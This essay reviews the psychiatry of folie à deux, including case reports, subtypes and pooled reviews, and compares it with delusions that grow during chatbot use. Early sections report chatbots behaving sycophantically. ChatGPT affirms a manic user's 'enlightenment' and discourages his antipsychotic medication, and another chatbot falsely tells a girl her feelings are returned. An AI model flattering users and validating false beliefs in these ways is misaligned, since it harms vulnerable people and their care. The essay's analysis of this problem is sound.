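# Folie à deux and chatbots: what research on shared delusions explains about users and agreeable AI

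## Shared delusions, agreeable chatbots and the comparison between them

Folie à deux, French for "madness of two", is a delusion shared by two closely associated people. The French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret named it in 1877, and psychiatrists have since learned about it mainly from reports of single cases. Since 2025, psychiatrists and AI researchers have also used the name for cases in which a person's false beliefs grow during long conversations with a chatbot built on a large language model.

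In *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters*, Shaikh and Lai (2022) describe 62-year-old twins who came to a New York emergency department together, both convinced that a "magic man" lived in their bodies and made them weak. The hospital put them in separate units. One sister improved markedly by the second day, while the other, whose schizophrenia began at 18, improved slowly on medication.

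*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event and came to believe he was having a spiritual awakening. When he asked ChatGPT whether he had "completed life", it replied that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". Doctors detained and treated him and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He recovered over the following weeks.

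Each patient had a trusted source of support for the belief and had withdrawn from people who might have doubted it. The twins had withdrawn from company after their mother died, and the man wrote afterwards that he had started ignoring his family, friends and doctors. The cases differ in where the belief began. The twin who improved quickly had lived all her life with her sister, who had been ill for decades and who, in the doctors' view, was the source of the delusion about the magic man. The man seems to have brought his awakening to ChatGPT himself, and the replies then enlarged it.

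Neither case is strong evidence about cause. The twin who recovered quickly started an antipsychotic on the same day she improved, so the effects of the drug and the separation are hard to tell apart, although her family said she denied any delusions whenever she was away from her sister. The man had slept about five hours in six nights, and Shah and Morrin think the drugs he took are a more likely cause of his illness than the chatbot.

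### What makes a belief a delusion

A delusion is a fixed false belief that persists despite contrary evidence. The wording in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has changed slightly. The fourth edition uses "false belief", while a passage in the fifth uses "fixed beliefs", according to *Delusions in DSM 5*, a 2013 blog post on Imperfect Cognitions. The fifth edition also keeps the older definition, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Under that definition, the person holds on to the belief despite what almost everyone else thinks and despite obvious proof that it is wrong.

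Many false beliefs are errors, which people usually give up more readily than delusions when someone corrects them. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot falsely told her that a romantic interest returned her feelings. Believing this because the source seemed confident and impartial is an error, much like trusting a bad reference book, and one frank conversation might correct it. By the time her parents brought her to hospital, however, the girl also had delusions of grandeur, as part of a manic state that took three weeks of treatment to resolve. Chatbots give false information to many people, so counting every falsehood a user believes as a delusion would make the problem look far more common than it is.

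The manual also excludes beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith. Belief in black magic may have been ordinary where the twins grew up, but only they believed that one particular magician had moved into their bodies. Folie à deux is hard to reconcile with this exclusion because another person does share the belief. One other person hardly makes a subculture, though nobody has fixed how many believers would. A chatbot that affirms the belief does not add to the number of people who hold it.

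The boundaries are less clear than the manual's wording suggests. Philosophers still debate how delusions differ from other unusual or irrational beliefs, including belief in conspiracy theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *What Makes a Belief Delusional?*, Bortolotti, Gunn and Sullivan-Bissett observe that definitions rely on features such as poor evidence, fixity and harm, and leave out mechanisms because researchers do not agree on what causes delusions. A belief can therefore be a delusion whether a sister, a drug or a chatbot contributed to it, and calling it a delusion does not identify which of them did.

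Psychosis, the wider term, is a state of lost contact with reality that may include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thought. Shah and Morrin's patient had delusions and racing thoughts but no hallucinations. The press calls cases like his "AI psychosis". Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, use the phrase only as a descriptive label, not as a new diagnosis or a claim about cause. "Chatbot-associated delusions" is a narrower and safer term for delusions that begin or worsen during chatbot use, whatever their cause.

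The primary is the person who first has the delusion, and the secondary is the person who adopts it. StatPearls, an online medical reference work, describes the standard case as a primary with a psychotic disorder who influences a secondary without one. The twins don't fit this description well, because the secondary had herself been diagnosed with psychosis ten years earlier. The fourth edition of the American manual called the condition shared psychotic disorder, and the international classification, ICD-10, calls it induced delusional disorder. Most of the research literature still uses the French name.

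Separation, which means keeping the primary and secondary apart as a treatment, can require more than placing them on different wards. *A Case Report of Folie'a Deux* (Nishihara and Nakamura, 1993) describes a woman who shared her husband's belief in a set of demons and was in hospital after he killed two people. She said the demons grew more active during and after telephone calls with him. Staff saw both of them get worse when they met, and stopped the calls and visits. Her symptoms then eased considerably, again with the help of an antipsychotic, but she continued to hear voices, as she had since long before she met him.

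### How a chatbot comes to agree

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains how a chatbot can come to take the partner's place. Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from the text before it. To produce a reply, the software draws a token from the probabilities the model assigns, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. At every turn, the model receives the entire conversation so far, along with any standing instructions from the company or the user.

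The text that the model is continuing therefore includes what the user said an hour ago. After forty messages about a cosmic awakening, a similar reply is more likely than it would have been at the start of the conversation.

Much of the bias towards agreement comes from a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score samples of the model's replies, and developers use the scores to adjust the model to produce more of the kinds of reply that scored well. Because people like to hear their own views confirmed, they give higher scores to replies that validate them, and training makes such replies more likely. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when this makes its replies less accurate.

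This can happen without any developer wanting it. Developers would like to reward accuracy and the user's long-term good, but in training they can only measure something closer to a thumbs-up, which a reply can earn without being accurate or good for anybody. Training can also have side effects that are hard to foresee. Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to give more empathetic replies also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and validate users' incorrect beliefs. Users may then seek out the more agreeable chatbots, which does nothing to discourage the tendency.

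Chatbots tend to agree with users, but not consistently. ChatGPT advised Shah and Morrin's patient to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. The transcript contains no request for supportive answers, though he may have made one in a different chat. When he later gave the same prompt to "a different language model", which he doesn't identify, the reply suggested that he speak to a doctor or other health professional.

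A chatbot's agreement is weak evidence that a belief is true, and agreement from a friend who often disagrees is more informative. A chatbot's replies sound fluent and confident whether or not they are accurate, and Dohnány and colleagues add that models change their answers too readily when a user objects. A user who argues a chatbot into agreeing may feel that he has persuaded a sceptic, though he has learned only how easily its answers change.

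How much carries over from one day to the next depends on the product. Without stored memory, a new conversation contains none of the user's earlier ideas. Many chatbots now store information about the user and supply it to the model in later conversations, so yesterday's awakening can enter today's conversation before the user mentions it. Erasing the memory removes the stored ideas but not the sycophancy, which training built into the model. The user also still holds the belief and can bring it up again in the first message of the next chat. Human pairs have no equivalent of this reset. When the hospital separated the twins, the primary still had her delusion in the other unit.

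A chatbot can "share" a delusion only figuratively. Dohnány and colleagues use words such as "belief" to describe a model's capacity to play the role of someone who has beliefs, and make no strong claim about what happens inside the model.

### Testing the comparison

Psychiatrists have explained folie à deux by the dominance of the primary, the isolation of the pair, the vulnerability of the secondary and the way two people reinforce each other. They have also expected the secondary to recover on separation. Each of these has an apparent match in the use of chatbots, and it is tempting to carry the whole set across at once. But the mechanisms do not stand or fall together, so each needs its own answers to three questions:

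1. Is the mechanism well supported in people?
2. Does the chatbot setting contain a counterpart to it?
3. Does evidence show that counterpart at work, changing what users believe or whether they recover?

Evidence on separating people who share a delusion is mixed. In *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006) reviewed published cases and found no support for the common belief that separation alone is enough to treat the secondary. A ward can similarly restrict a patient's access to ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether this helps. Shah and Morrin's patient improved under such a restriction, but he had also stopped taking drugs, begun to sleep and spent part of the time on an antipsychotic. Shah and Morrin compare the restriction to reducing harsh sensory stimuli on a ward, which is a more modest idea than removing the source of a delusion.

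Sycophantic replies might well entrench chatbot users' delusions even if the dominant primary in folie à deux turned out to be a myth. The argument would then have to rest entirely on evidence from chatbot users, and folie à deux would have contributed little more than a name.

The comparison is most useful for suggesting things to check. StatPearls warns that psychiatrists may treat a primary without learning that somebody at home shares the delusion, and it recommends taking a history from a third person. A chatbot is at least as easy to miss. The 13-year-old's parents found thousands of messages, going back three months, only after they had confiscated her phone. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask whether a chatbot has confirmed beliefs that other people have questioned, and whether the patient now talks less to friends and family. The comparison also suggests treatments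 to test. If contact with a partner keeps some delusions going, it is worth trying a period without the chatbot and carefully recording what happens.

The comparison also risks importing untested assumptions. Arnone and colleagues complain that the early criteria for folie à deux built in ideas about its causes "with little supporting evidence or critical examination", and that later diagnostic criteria changed very little. Those criteria rest largely on case reports, which doctors tend to write when a case is striking.

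Some of the apparent evidence that separation works is also circular. StatPearls advises clinicians to consider another diagnosis if the delusions persist after separation. Shaikh and Lai classed the twins' illness as *folie imposée*, the subtype in which a primary imposes a delusion on a secondary, because the secondary's delusions subsided soon after the sisters parted. Doctors who classify cases this way will find that separation works because they have classified the cases where it failed as something else.

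The roles of primary and secondary can also mislead. A chatbot user who is the secondary should, in the classic account, recover quickly once separated from the chatbot. But if he had the delusion first and brought it to the conversation, he is the primary, and his closest precedent is the other twin, who improved only slowly, and on medication, after the same separation.

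## 1877 to 2006: the first description and what pooled case reports made of it

The roles of primary and secondary come from the paper in which Lasègue and Falret named folie à deux. William Harvey had already recorded a case in 1651, according to *Crime and Folie À Deux*, a review with a case history. In his 1892 Geneva medical thesis, *Étude sur la contagion de la folie*, Pronier lists several French and German doctors who published on the subject between 1846 and 1877. He credits Lasègue and Falret as the first to propose laws for when a delusion passes from one person to another.

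### The three conditions of 1877

Bhutani and Huremovic (2021), in *Folie a Deux*, summarise the laws as three conditions:

1. The primary is the more active and intelligent of the two, and imposes the delusion on a passive, less intelligent secondary.
2. The two live closely together, with no outside influence.
3. The delusion has some plausibility and draws on common experiences, hopes and fears.

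Costa Pereira (2006), in *A loucura como fenômeno transindividual*, quotes some of Lasègue and Falret's original wording in Portuguese translation. They treated the problem as an equation with two terms, an active patient and a receptive person. The receptive person had to be of weak intelligence and inclined to docility, be in constant contact with the patient, and have a personal stake in the delusion. They compared him to the victim of a fraud, who falls for the scheme because he hopes to gain by it. In their view, nobody gives in to another person's madness unless it promises something he has long dreamed of.

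In Lasègue and Falret's 1877 account, the secondary is not ill in the way the primary is. According to *Crime and Folie À Deux*, they considered him "absurdly credulous" rather than truly psychotic. Later reviewers have criticized this part of the account most strongly.

*Shared Psychotic Disorder and Criminal Responsibility* (Joshi, Frierson and Gunter, 2006) describes three sisters in South Carolina who fit two of the conditions well and the other badly. Over about a year and a half, the sisters became inseparable, held their own prayer services and cut themselves off from everyone else, including relatives. After three days of prayer without sleep, the youngest was convinced that God meant them to have a house she had seen some months earlier. She had always wanted one like it. The three drove there in their pyjamas, broke the windows and fought with the police.

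The sisters had a closed life together and a cherished dream, but nothing in the case suggests that the more intelligent sister imposed her ideas on the less intelligent ones. The leader was the youngest, a 21-year-old who had left college early, and one of her two followers was a schoolteacher with a degree.

### Four subtypes

According to Pronier, other doctors soon described pairs who did not fit the 1877 account. In 1880 Régis described people who live together, face the same harmful circumstances and become deluded at the same time, without either influencing the other. A year later Marandon de Montyel distinguished secondaries who only believe what the primary tells them from those who make the ideas their own and develop them. In 1942 the American psychiatrist Gralnick reviewed 103 cases and set out the four subtypes that psychiatrists still cite.

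| Subtype | Who starts the delusion | Whether it outlasts contact |
|---|---|---|
| *Folie imposée* (imposed) | The primary. The secondary accepts it with little resistance. | The secondary gives it up after separation. |
| *Folie simultanée* (simultaneous) | Both people, at about the same time. Both were already predisposed to psychosis. | It persists in both. |
| *Folie communiquée* (communicated) | The primary. The secondary resists for a long time before accepting it. | The secondary keeps it after separation. |
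| *Folie induite* (induced) | One person with psychosis passes new delusions to another who already has psychosis. | The definition leaves this open. |

Only *folie imposée* matches what Lasègue and Falret described. In *folie simultanée* there is no primary, and in *folie induite* the secondary was already psychotic. Vojteková (2001, *Psychopatologická identifikácia roly chorého pri indukovanej psychóze*) adds that partners in *folie simultanée* influence each other only after the psychosis has broken out. She describes *folie communiquée* as the rarest type.

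The scheme makes unusual pairs easier to describe, but it also makes the first condition harder to disprove, because psychiatrists can classify a pair without a dominant partner as *simultanée*. It protects the belief that separation works in much the same way. Pronier was already reporting that another doctor, Knittel, had found many cases that fell between the types.

The labels are also hard to apply in practice, because two of the four depend on what happens later. *Folie à deux* (Suresh Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2005) describes a 40-year-old mother in Kerala, in southern India, and her 20-year-old son, who both believed that the neighbours were trying to kill them by witchcraft and black magic. The doctors put them in separate wards and kept the son off medication for nearly a week to find out whether his illness was imposed or simultaneous. He got worse, so they gave him antipsychotics,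 and he recovered within a month. They still classed the case as *folie imposée*, because the mother was dominant and had been deluded first. By the definition in the table, the son's failure to improve on separation alone should at least have cast doubt on that classification.

### Pooling the case reports

A single pair can only illustrate the condition, so reviewers have tested claims about it by pooling published case reports. They look for the same items in each report, such as age, sex, relationship and diagnosis, and count them. Pronier pooled 104 cases, 100 of them from French and German publications, and Gralnick pooled a similar number. Three later reviews extend the count to the year 2005.

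The earliest of the three is *Induced psychotic disorder* (1993), in which Mentjox, van Houten and Kooiman reviewed reports published since 1974. Of the 76 they found, 59 concerned pairs and 17 larger groups. They also described their own case of a family in which the roles of primary and secondary were reversed.

Silveira and Seeman (1995), in *Shared psychotic disorder*, covered a longer period, 1942 to 1993, and included only cases that met the American diagnostic manual's criteria for shared psychotic disorder, 61 in all. For each case, they recorded the relationship between the two people, the secondary's other disorders and family history, and whether the pair was isolated, among other details.

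Arnone and colleagues extended that review to cover the end of 1993 to 2005. They searched in all languages, found 64 cases and kept 42. Each report had to make clear who was the primary and who was the secondary, and it could have only one secondary. They printed their results next to Silveira and Seeman's, and most of the figures in the following table come from that comparison.

| | 1942–1993 (61 cases) | 1993–2005 (42 cases) |
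|---|---|---|
| Married or cohabiting couples | 18 | 22 |
| Parent and child | 19 | 8 |
| Siblings | 18 | 11 |
| Friends | 6 | 1 |
| Women among the secondaries | 38 | 28 |
| Secondary described as passive | not stated | 5 |
| Pair socially isolated | 84% or 67.3% (sources differ) | 27 (64.3%) |
| Secondary with a further disorder | 48 (89% of 54) | 12 (28.6%) |
| Secondary with psychiatric illness in the family | 33 (54.1%) | 12 (28.6%) |

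These numbers come from reports that favour striking cases and include only pairs whose shared delusion a doctor noticed. Bhutani and Huremovic found their pair by accident. A 47-year-old woman was in hospital with gastroenteritis, and on the day she was due to go home she hid under the bed and demanded the FBI. Her mother, who had been sleeping in the room and whom the psychiatrists at first took for another patient, stood up and said it was all true. Had the mother stayed at home, the daughter might have been recorded as a woman with paranoia, or not recorded at all. Many quiet pairs who cope well enough are probably missing from the literature.

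The diagnostic criteria also limited which cases were included. Arnone and colleagues report, for example, that the two people's delusions were of the same type in every case and equally intense in 98%, but two people with different delusions would never have received the diagnosis.

Counts of secondaries by sex explain little by themselves, since similar majorities of women led to different conclusions. Pronier found 75 women and 38 men among the adults who took over a delusion, and attributed this to women's emotional and suggestible nature. Silveira and Seeman concluded that the sexes were affected equally often, although 38 of their 61 secondaries were women. Arnone and colleagues had 28 women and 14 men, and reported no statistically significant difference. That seems to be a mistake, because the test statistic they print, 4.67 with one degree of freedom, corresponds to a probability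 of about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Women have outnumbered men among published secondaries by about two to one since the nineteenth century. Pronier's explanation doesn't follow from this, because women may have spent more time shut in at home with a deluded relative, or doctors may have been readier to see a woman as the follower. The later counts don't support his explanation either, because women also outnumbered men among the primaries, by 43 to 18 in the earlier period and 28 to 13 in the later one.

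### Dominance

Arnone and colleagues record a passive personality in only five of the 42 secondaries. (They print this as 5.9%, which would be right for a total of 85, but five out of 42 is 11.9%.) The other 37 may still have been passive, so this count does not show that the dominant primary is a myth.

But a reviewer can count only what the doctors wrote down. When a case report does not mention passivity, the secondary may have been assertive, or the doctor may have noticed passivity and not recorded it, or never considered it. Other entries in the same list show how much must be missing. Arnone and colleagues count one secondary with language difficulties and one with adverse life events, and it is hard to believe that only one person in 42 had been through a difficult time before developing a delusion. The counts show how often doctors mentioned such things, so five is best read as the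 minimum number of passive secondaries.

The evidence for dominance is no better. Pronier explains that, by convention, doctors called the person who gave the delusion "active" and the person who received it "passive". If "passive" means "received the delusion", then every secondary is passive and the first condition is true by definition. It becomes a real claim only if someone judges the two personalities without relying on who was deluded first. Doctors who meet a pair after both have become ill, and who have already decided which is the secondary, will struggle to do that.

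Joshi and colleagues note that reports of secondaries as younger, less intelligent, more gullible and more passive have not held up consistently. Age is the easiest of these to check. In Arnone and colleagues' cases, primaries averaged 52.7 years old and secondaries 45.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few cases, this is weak evidence either way. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, treating the two groups as independent, gives a range from secondaries being one year older on average to 15 years younger.

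The relationships are a little more informative. Across both periods, the husband was the primary in 22 couples and the wife in 18. The split should be more lopsided if the partner with more authority in the household usually led and that partner was usually the husband. Parents did lead more often than children. Arnone and colleagues say that Silveira and Seeman found the child to be the secondary in 73.7% of parent-child pairs, or 14 of 19. That leaves five parents who took on a delusion from a son or daughter, but Arnone and colleagues' own table gives none, which can't be right if the percentage is. Age and sex are also crude stand-ins for dominance, since a forceful daughter can dominate a frail mother.

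Case selection matters most here. Arnone and colleagues left out reports that did not clearly separate the primary from the secondary patient. This was sensible if the aim was to compare the two groups, but it removed the pairs that would be the strongest evidence against the idea of a fixed dominant partner.

The same would probably have happened with the mother and daughter Bhutani and Huremovic described. The doctors could not tell which of them had induced the delusion in the other. The daughter had upset her mother by telling her more about a supposed crime, which suggests that the delusion began with the daughter, but the doctors thought she might equally have been elaborating on her mother's idea. In the joint interview, the mother was more frightened, tried to tell the doctors more and argued against going home, but the daughter kept interrupting her and eventually got her way.

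Marotte and Dantin (2026), in *Folie à deux*, describe a 51-year-old woman and her mother in similar terms. The two dealt with each other as equals in some respects, while in others one led and the other complied. Marotte and Dantin suggest that the delusion may have been an attempt to balance the power between them, though this is a speculative reading of one family. Mentjox and colleagues, drawing on 76 published descriptions, also found primary and secondary hard to tell apart in some cases, because the people involved influenced each other and sometimes switched roles.

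Few psychiatrists would now argue that a delusion passes only from a dominant person to a submissive one, and role reversals and the case of the three sisters count against it. It is still plausible that a submissive person living with a deluded and forceful one runs a higher risk than an assertive person would. The mother and son from Kerala fit this well. She kept him indoors, and his doctors describe him as passive and dependent by nature. But none of the reviews tested the idea, and they could not have done so with the case reports they had.

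### Isolation

There are much better figures for isolation. Arnone and colleagues found it in 27 of their 42 cases (64.3%) and give 84% for the earlier period. But Silveira and Seeman, who reviewed the earlier cases, give 67.3% in their abstract. The 84% also looks doubtful because Arnone and colleagues attach it to a count of 53 cases, and 53 out of 61 is 87%. If Silveira and Seeman's figure is right, isolation was about equally common in the two periods rather than falling from 84% to 64%.

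In either case, most published pairs were isolated. How much this shows depends on what the doctors meant by "isolated", which Arnone and colleagues do not define. Bhutani and Huremovic's pair had lived alone together for 27 years, since the father's death, and neither had a job. But the doctors also assumed that nobody else influenced the two because the pair could name no one for the hospital to contact. That is a reasonable inference on a busy ward, but it is also the kind that a later reviewer will count as a finding. Reviewers are just as likely to miss isolation, since a report that doesn't mention a pair's friends doesn't show that they had any.

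The larger problem is the lack of a comparison group. Suresh Kumar and colleagues point out that many people with schizophrenia live closely with relatives, hardly any of whom adopt their delusions. We can't tell whether isolation makes a difference without knowing how isolated those other families are.

An invented example shows why. Suppose researchers find 100 households in which a second person has come to share a delusion, and 64 of them are isolated. They also find 1,000 households in which one person has a delusion and nobody else shares it. If 640 of these are also isolated, isolation makes no difference, since the delusion is shared in about 9% of both the isolated and the other households in the study. If only 200 of the 1,000 are isolated, the delusion is shared in about 24% of the isolated households and about 4% of the rest. The reviews supply only the 64% figure, which is the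 same in both cases.

The figure is likely to be high among the families where nobody else is deluded, because serious mental illness tends to isolate people, and persecutory delusions do so almost by their nature. The mother in Kerala stopped visiting her neighbours because she thought they were poisoning her water. She then ended her son's contact with them, and began to suspect her own relatives when she saw them talking to the neighbours.

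Her illness had begun about eight years before she came to hospital, and his about four. In this family, then, isolation was probably a result of the mother's delusion as well as a possible cause of the son's. A delusion that drives visitors away removes people who might have contradicted it. This sequence makes the bare count even harder to interpret, because some of the isolation will be there whether or not it harms the second person.

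The second condition of 1877 also requires a long life together, but Arnone and colleagues' two averages on this can't both be right. They report that the relationship lasted an average of 30.7 months and that the secondary was exposed to the primary's psychosis for an average of 73 months. Nobody can be exposed to a partner's psychosis for longer than they have known the partner. The averages come from slightly different sets of cases (32 and 35), but that can't explain the gap, since the longest relationship they list is 81 months and the longest exposure is 336.

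Almost all these pairs were spouses, siblings, or parents and children, and a maximum relationship length of under seven years makes no sense for adult sisters. The most likely explanation is that the relationship figures are in years but were mislabelled as months. An average of about 31 years, with a maximum of 81, would fit a sample that includes elderly people and twins. It would also be consistent with the earlier review, in which the longest relationship was 948 months, or 79 years. If this guess is right, the typical secondary had known the primary for decades and had lived with the psychosis for about six years. That would support Lasègue and Falret's picture of a long shared life, although the table as published does not.

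Isolation is still the best documented of the three conditions. It is common in every modern count, and there is an obvious way it could contribute. It does not seem to be necessary, since about a third of the reports do not mention it. Nobody has measured how much it raises the risk.

### A believable delusion

None of the three modern reviews tested the third condition directly. The closest they come is a count of the delusions by theme. Persecution was by far the most common, with 46 cases in the earlier period and 30 of the 53 delusions that Arnone and colleagues list for the later one. Grandiose delusions came next, with 8 in the earlier period and 13 in the later one.

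Bhutani and Huremovic see some support for Lasègue and Falret here. They argue that because crimes and wiretaps exist, a relative might find them easier to believe in than some of the stranger delusions of schizophrenia, such as the conviction that other people can hear one's thoughts. They may be right, but persecution is also a very common theme in delusions that nobody else shares. To show that plausible delusions spread more easily, researchers would have to compare shared delusions with unshared ones. Some published cases also involve very implausible beliefs. The reports that Arnone and colleagues pooled include one on abduction by aliens and another on incubus syndrome, the belief that a demon or unseen lover visits at night.

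A defender of the 1877 account could reply that a delusion only has to be plausible to the pair. Suresh Kumar and colleagues' second case shows how much that reading would allow. An eight-year-old boy, interviewed without his mother, told doctors that his father and his father's men regularly took him away in a jeep to assault him. He showed them "scar marks" that were the normal creases of his groin. His mother had told the same story, although neither of them had been in contact with the father for years. The story was presumably quite believable to a child who depended on his mother for everything.

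Lasègue and Falret's comparison with fraud required the secondary to gain something, but the boy had no apparent gain. Bhutani and Huremovic's summary counts fears as well as hopes. Most delusions express one or the other, so this condition excludes very little. It may be useful for a doctor to ask about, but it hardly helps predict who will come to share a delusion.

### Vulnerability and the rival reading

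Lasègue and Falret described the secondary as credulous but otherwise sane. The pooled cases suggest that many secondaries were less healthy. Arnone and colleagues report that between 28.6% and 89% of secondaries had a comorbidity, meaning another psychiatric or cognitive disorder.

The range is wide mostly because its two ends measure different things. The lower figure is 12 of 42 secondaries in the later period. Six of these had schizophrenia, three depression, two bipolar disorder and one cognitive impairment. The upper figure is 48 of 54 secondaries in the earlier period, and the disorders named there are dementia, depression and intellectual disability. Schizophrenia is absent from that list, perhaps because Silveira and Seeman included only cases that met the American manual's criteria, which, as Costa Pereira notes, rule out a secondary who was already psychotic.

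The 89% is also doubtful because, in the same table, Arnone and colleagues class all 54 of those secondaries as having "pure" shared delusional disorder, which would rule out any other disorder. Silveira and Seeman give no percentage in their abstract and report only that such disorders were common. At least a substantial minority of secondaries seem to have had another disorder, and quite possibly a majority did.

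Some of these findings are consistent with the 1877 account. Dementia and intellectual disability can make a person dependent on others and less able to check what those others say, which is close to what Lasègue and Falret meant by a weak intelligence. Schizophrenia in the secondary does count against the account, because it suggests that this person could have become deluded without the primary's influence.

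That possibility is the basis of a rival reading of folie à deux, in which the secondary was already likely to develop a psychotic illness and life with the primary only triggered it. The classic account holds that contact with the primary causes the delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Silveira and Seeman take a middle position, that the disorder probably arises in predisposed people who share a psychotic person's isolation. Arnone and colleagues go further and suggest that contact may determine only when the secondary falls ill, in someone who would have developed a psychiatric disorder anyway.

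They rely partly on family history. Silveira and Seeman found psychiatric illness in the families of 33 of their 61 secondaries, and Arnone and colleagues found it in 12 of their 42. These figures are weak evidence because many of the pairs were close blood relatives: 37 of the 61 in the earlier period and 19 of the 42 in the later one were siblings or parent and child. A woman whose sister has schizophrenia has a family history of schizophrenia, and that sister may be the primary from whom she took over the delusion. Arnone and colleagues do not say whether they left the primary out of the count. They also give no separate figure for husbands and wives, who would be the informative cases because they usually have no close ancestors in common.

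Other reviewers were less sure that heredity plays a part. Mentjox and colleagues found no further sign of a hereditary predisposition in secondaries, although they read many of the same reports as Silveira and Seeman. A century earlier, Pronier had the impression that heredity mattered somewhat more in folie à deux than in other mental illness, but he declined to give statistics because the family histories in his 104 cases were so incomplete. Records had improved somewhat by 2005, but Arnone and colleagues found a family history in only 10 of the 42 primaries, most of whom had a serious psychiatric illness. In many of the other cases, the doctor may not have reported one.

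Arnone and colleagues also argue that primaries and secondaries are similarly susceptible to illness, because the differences between them were not statistically significant. This argument is weak with so few cases. Ten primaries had been psychiatrically ill before the episode, compared with five secondaries. That difference may be due to chance, but it is hardly evidence that the two groups are the same.

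The couples are a problem for any version of the rival reading that depends on shared genes. Including friends, 24 of the 61 earlier pairs and 23 of the 42 later ones were probably not blood relatives. People may marry others with similar vulnerabilities, and two unrelated people can each be predisposed, but that doesn't by itself explain why both fell ill while living together. Chance alone would produce few such couples.

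Even on the rival reading, contact must play some part. A predisposition might explain why the son in Kerala became psychotic, but not why he believed that his mother's neighbours, in particular, were bewitching him. He must have got that belief from her, or from living in the same house with the same quarrels. Most likely, a predisposition does much to determine whether the second person becomes ill, and contact does much to determine what that person then believes. The balance probably differs from pair to pair. The teacher in South Carolina had no psychiatric history of her own, but her mother and one of her brothers had schizophrenia, so her case fits both the classic reading and the rival one.

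Following secondaries for many years would help to separate the two explanations. If contact only brings forward an illness that was coming anyway, many secondaries should fall ill again years later, with delusions unrelated to the primary. If contact was the cause, most should stay well once it has ended. Mentjox and colleagues noted that published reports seldom mention long-term results. The son in Kerala went to live with his uncle and was still well at his last reported check-up, ten months after he left hospital.

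## 1993 to 2022: whether separation cures, and why the diagnosis was withdrawn

According to the classic account of folie à deux, separating the pair makes the secondary's delusion fade quickly, while the primary's delusion persists and needs treatment.

If that happened reliably, it would be strong evidence that the relationship was sustaining the secondary's belief. Both people leave home, sleep in a strange bed and talk to nurses, so if only the secondary recovers, those changes are unlikely to be the whole reason. The primary is therefore a control, but only a rough one, because the primary usually has the more serious illness and would probably recover more slowly anyway. Recovery after separation would be poor evidence of how the belief began, since a person can come to depend on a partner's reassurance about an idea that started elsewhere.

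### What the pooled cases record

Arnone and colleagues, who doubted that separation alone is enough, recorded these treatments for their 42 pairs:

| Treatment | Primaries | Secondaries |
|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 5 | 8 |
| Separation and medication | 14 | 13 |
| Medication alone | 30 | 26 |
| Medication in combination | 5 | 2 |
| Psychotherapy | 2 | 6 |

The first three figures for secondaries add up to 47, but there were only 42 secondaries, so the categories must overlap. "Medication alone" probably means a single kind of drug, since the next row counts combinations of drugs. On that reading, the 26 include people who were also separated from the primary, and the totals are 21 of the 42 pairs separated and 28 secondaries medicated. Half is fewer than the "most cases" that Arnone and colleagues mention in their text. The column for primaries gives 19 separations instead of 21,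 although the two figures should match because separating a pair separates both people.

The bigger problem is that the table doesn't record recovery. Arnone and colleagues infer from the heavy use of medication that separation was inadequate in many cases, but doctors may have prescribed medication before seeing whether separation worked. Even a count of recoveries would be hard to interpret, because doctors presumably medicate the secondaries who seem most ill and rely on separation for those who already seem to be improving.

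Two other reviews did compare outcomes, but their findings conflict. Mentjox and colleagues found better short-term results with separation, particularly in children. In *Shared psychotic disorder in children and young people*, Vigo, Ilzarbe and colleagues (2019) found that 18 of 45 children were initially separated from the adults involved, and their symptoms turned out no differently from those of the other 27.

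Separation ought to work best in children, if only because they depend so heavily on the adult. A null result in children is therefore evidence against the traditional claim, though not decisive evidence. With groups this small, Vigo and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the children removed from home may have been the worst affected. At least three of the 45 were also primaries, and nobody would expect separation to help them.

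Separation may work less well between close blood relatives. *Shared Psychotic Disorder with Sexual Delusions* (Lew-Starowicz, 2012) cites a review by Shiwach and Sobin in which most affected identical twins improved only briefly after separation, or not at all. By contrast, the Medscape article *Shared Psychotic Disorder* (Sharon, 2018) describes a woman who adopted the delusions of her husband, who had Huntington's disease, and improved quickly once she was away from him. We would expect this difference under the rival reading, because an identical twin is much more likely than a wife to have the same predisposition to psychosis, but a single married couple is weak evidence for it.

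### The twins in New York

Shaikh and Lai's twins are an exception to the pattern Shiwach and Sobin found, because they are identical and the secondary recovered fast. When they arrived, both scored 6 on the 1-to-7 severity scale of the Clinical Global Impression, a clinician's overall judgement of how ill a patient is. The primary took risperidone, which her doctors raised to 2 mg a day over a week. The secondary received 1.5 mg of paliperidone on the second day, when she improved markedly, and a long-acting injection on the sixth. In their discussion, Shaikh and Lai go further and say her delusions disappeared on the second day.

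Paliperidone is the main active substance the body makes from risperidone, so the twins were taking nearly the same drug. A first small dose might have calmed the secondary, but it seems unlikely to have removed a long-standing delusion within hours.

Better evidence comes from earlier admissions. The twins had often come to the emergency department on the same day with similar complaints. In the records of those visits, the secondary's symptoms also cleared soon after the sisters parted, while the primary's persisted. The records match the family's account. A change that recurs each time the sisters part and reunite is hard to attribute to chance. Medication may still have helped on those occasions too.

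A patient who stops expressing a delusion may still hold it. The daughter Bhutani and Huremovic met, who had demanded the FBI, realised that her demands were bringing her unwanted psychiatric attention and changed how she presented herself so that she could go home. The New York twin had been admitted many times and may have learned to do the same. The clinicians who made Shaikh and Lai's ratings presumably knew which sister was the primary, and that could have widened the gap between the sisters' ratings.

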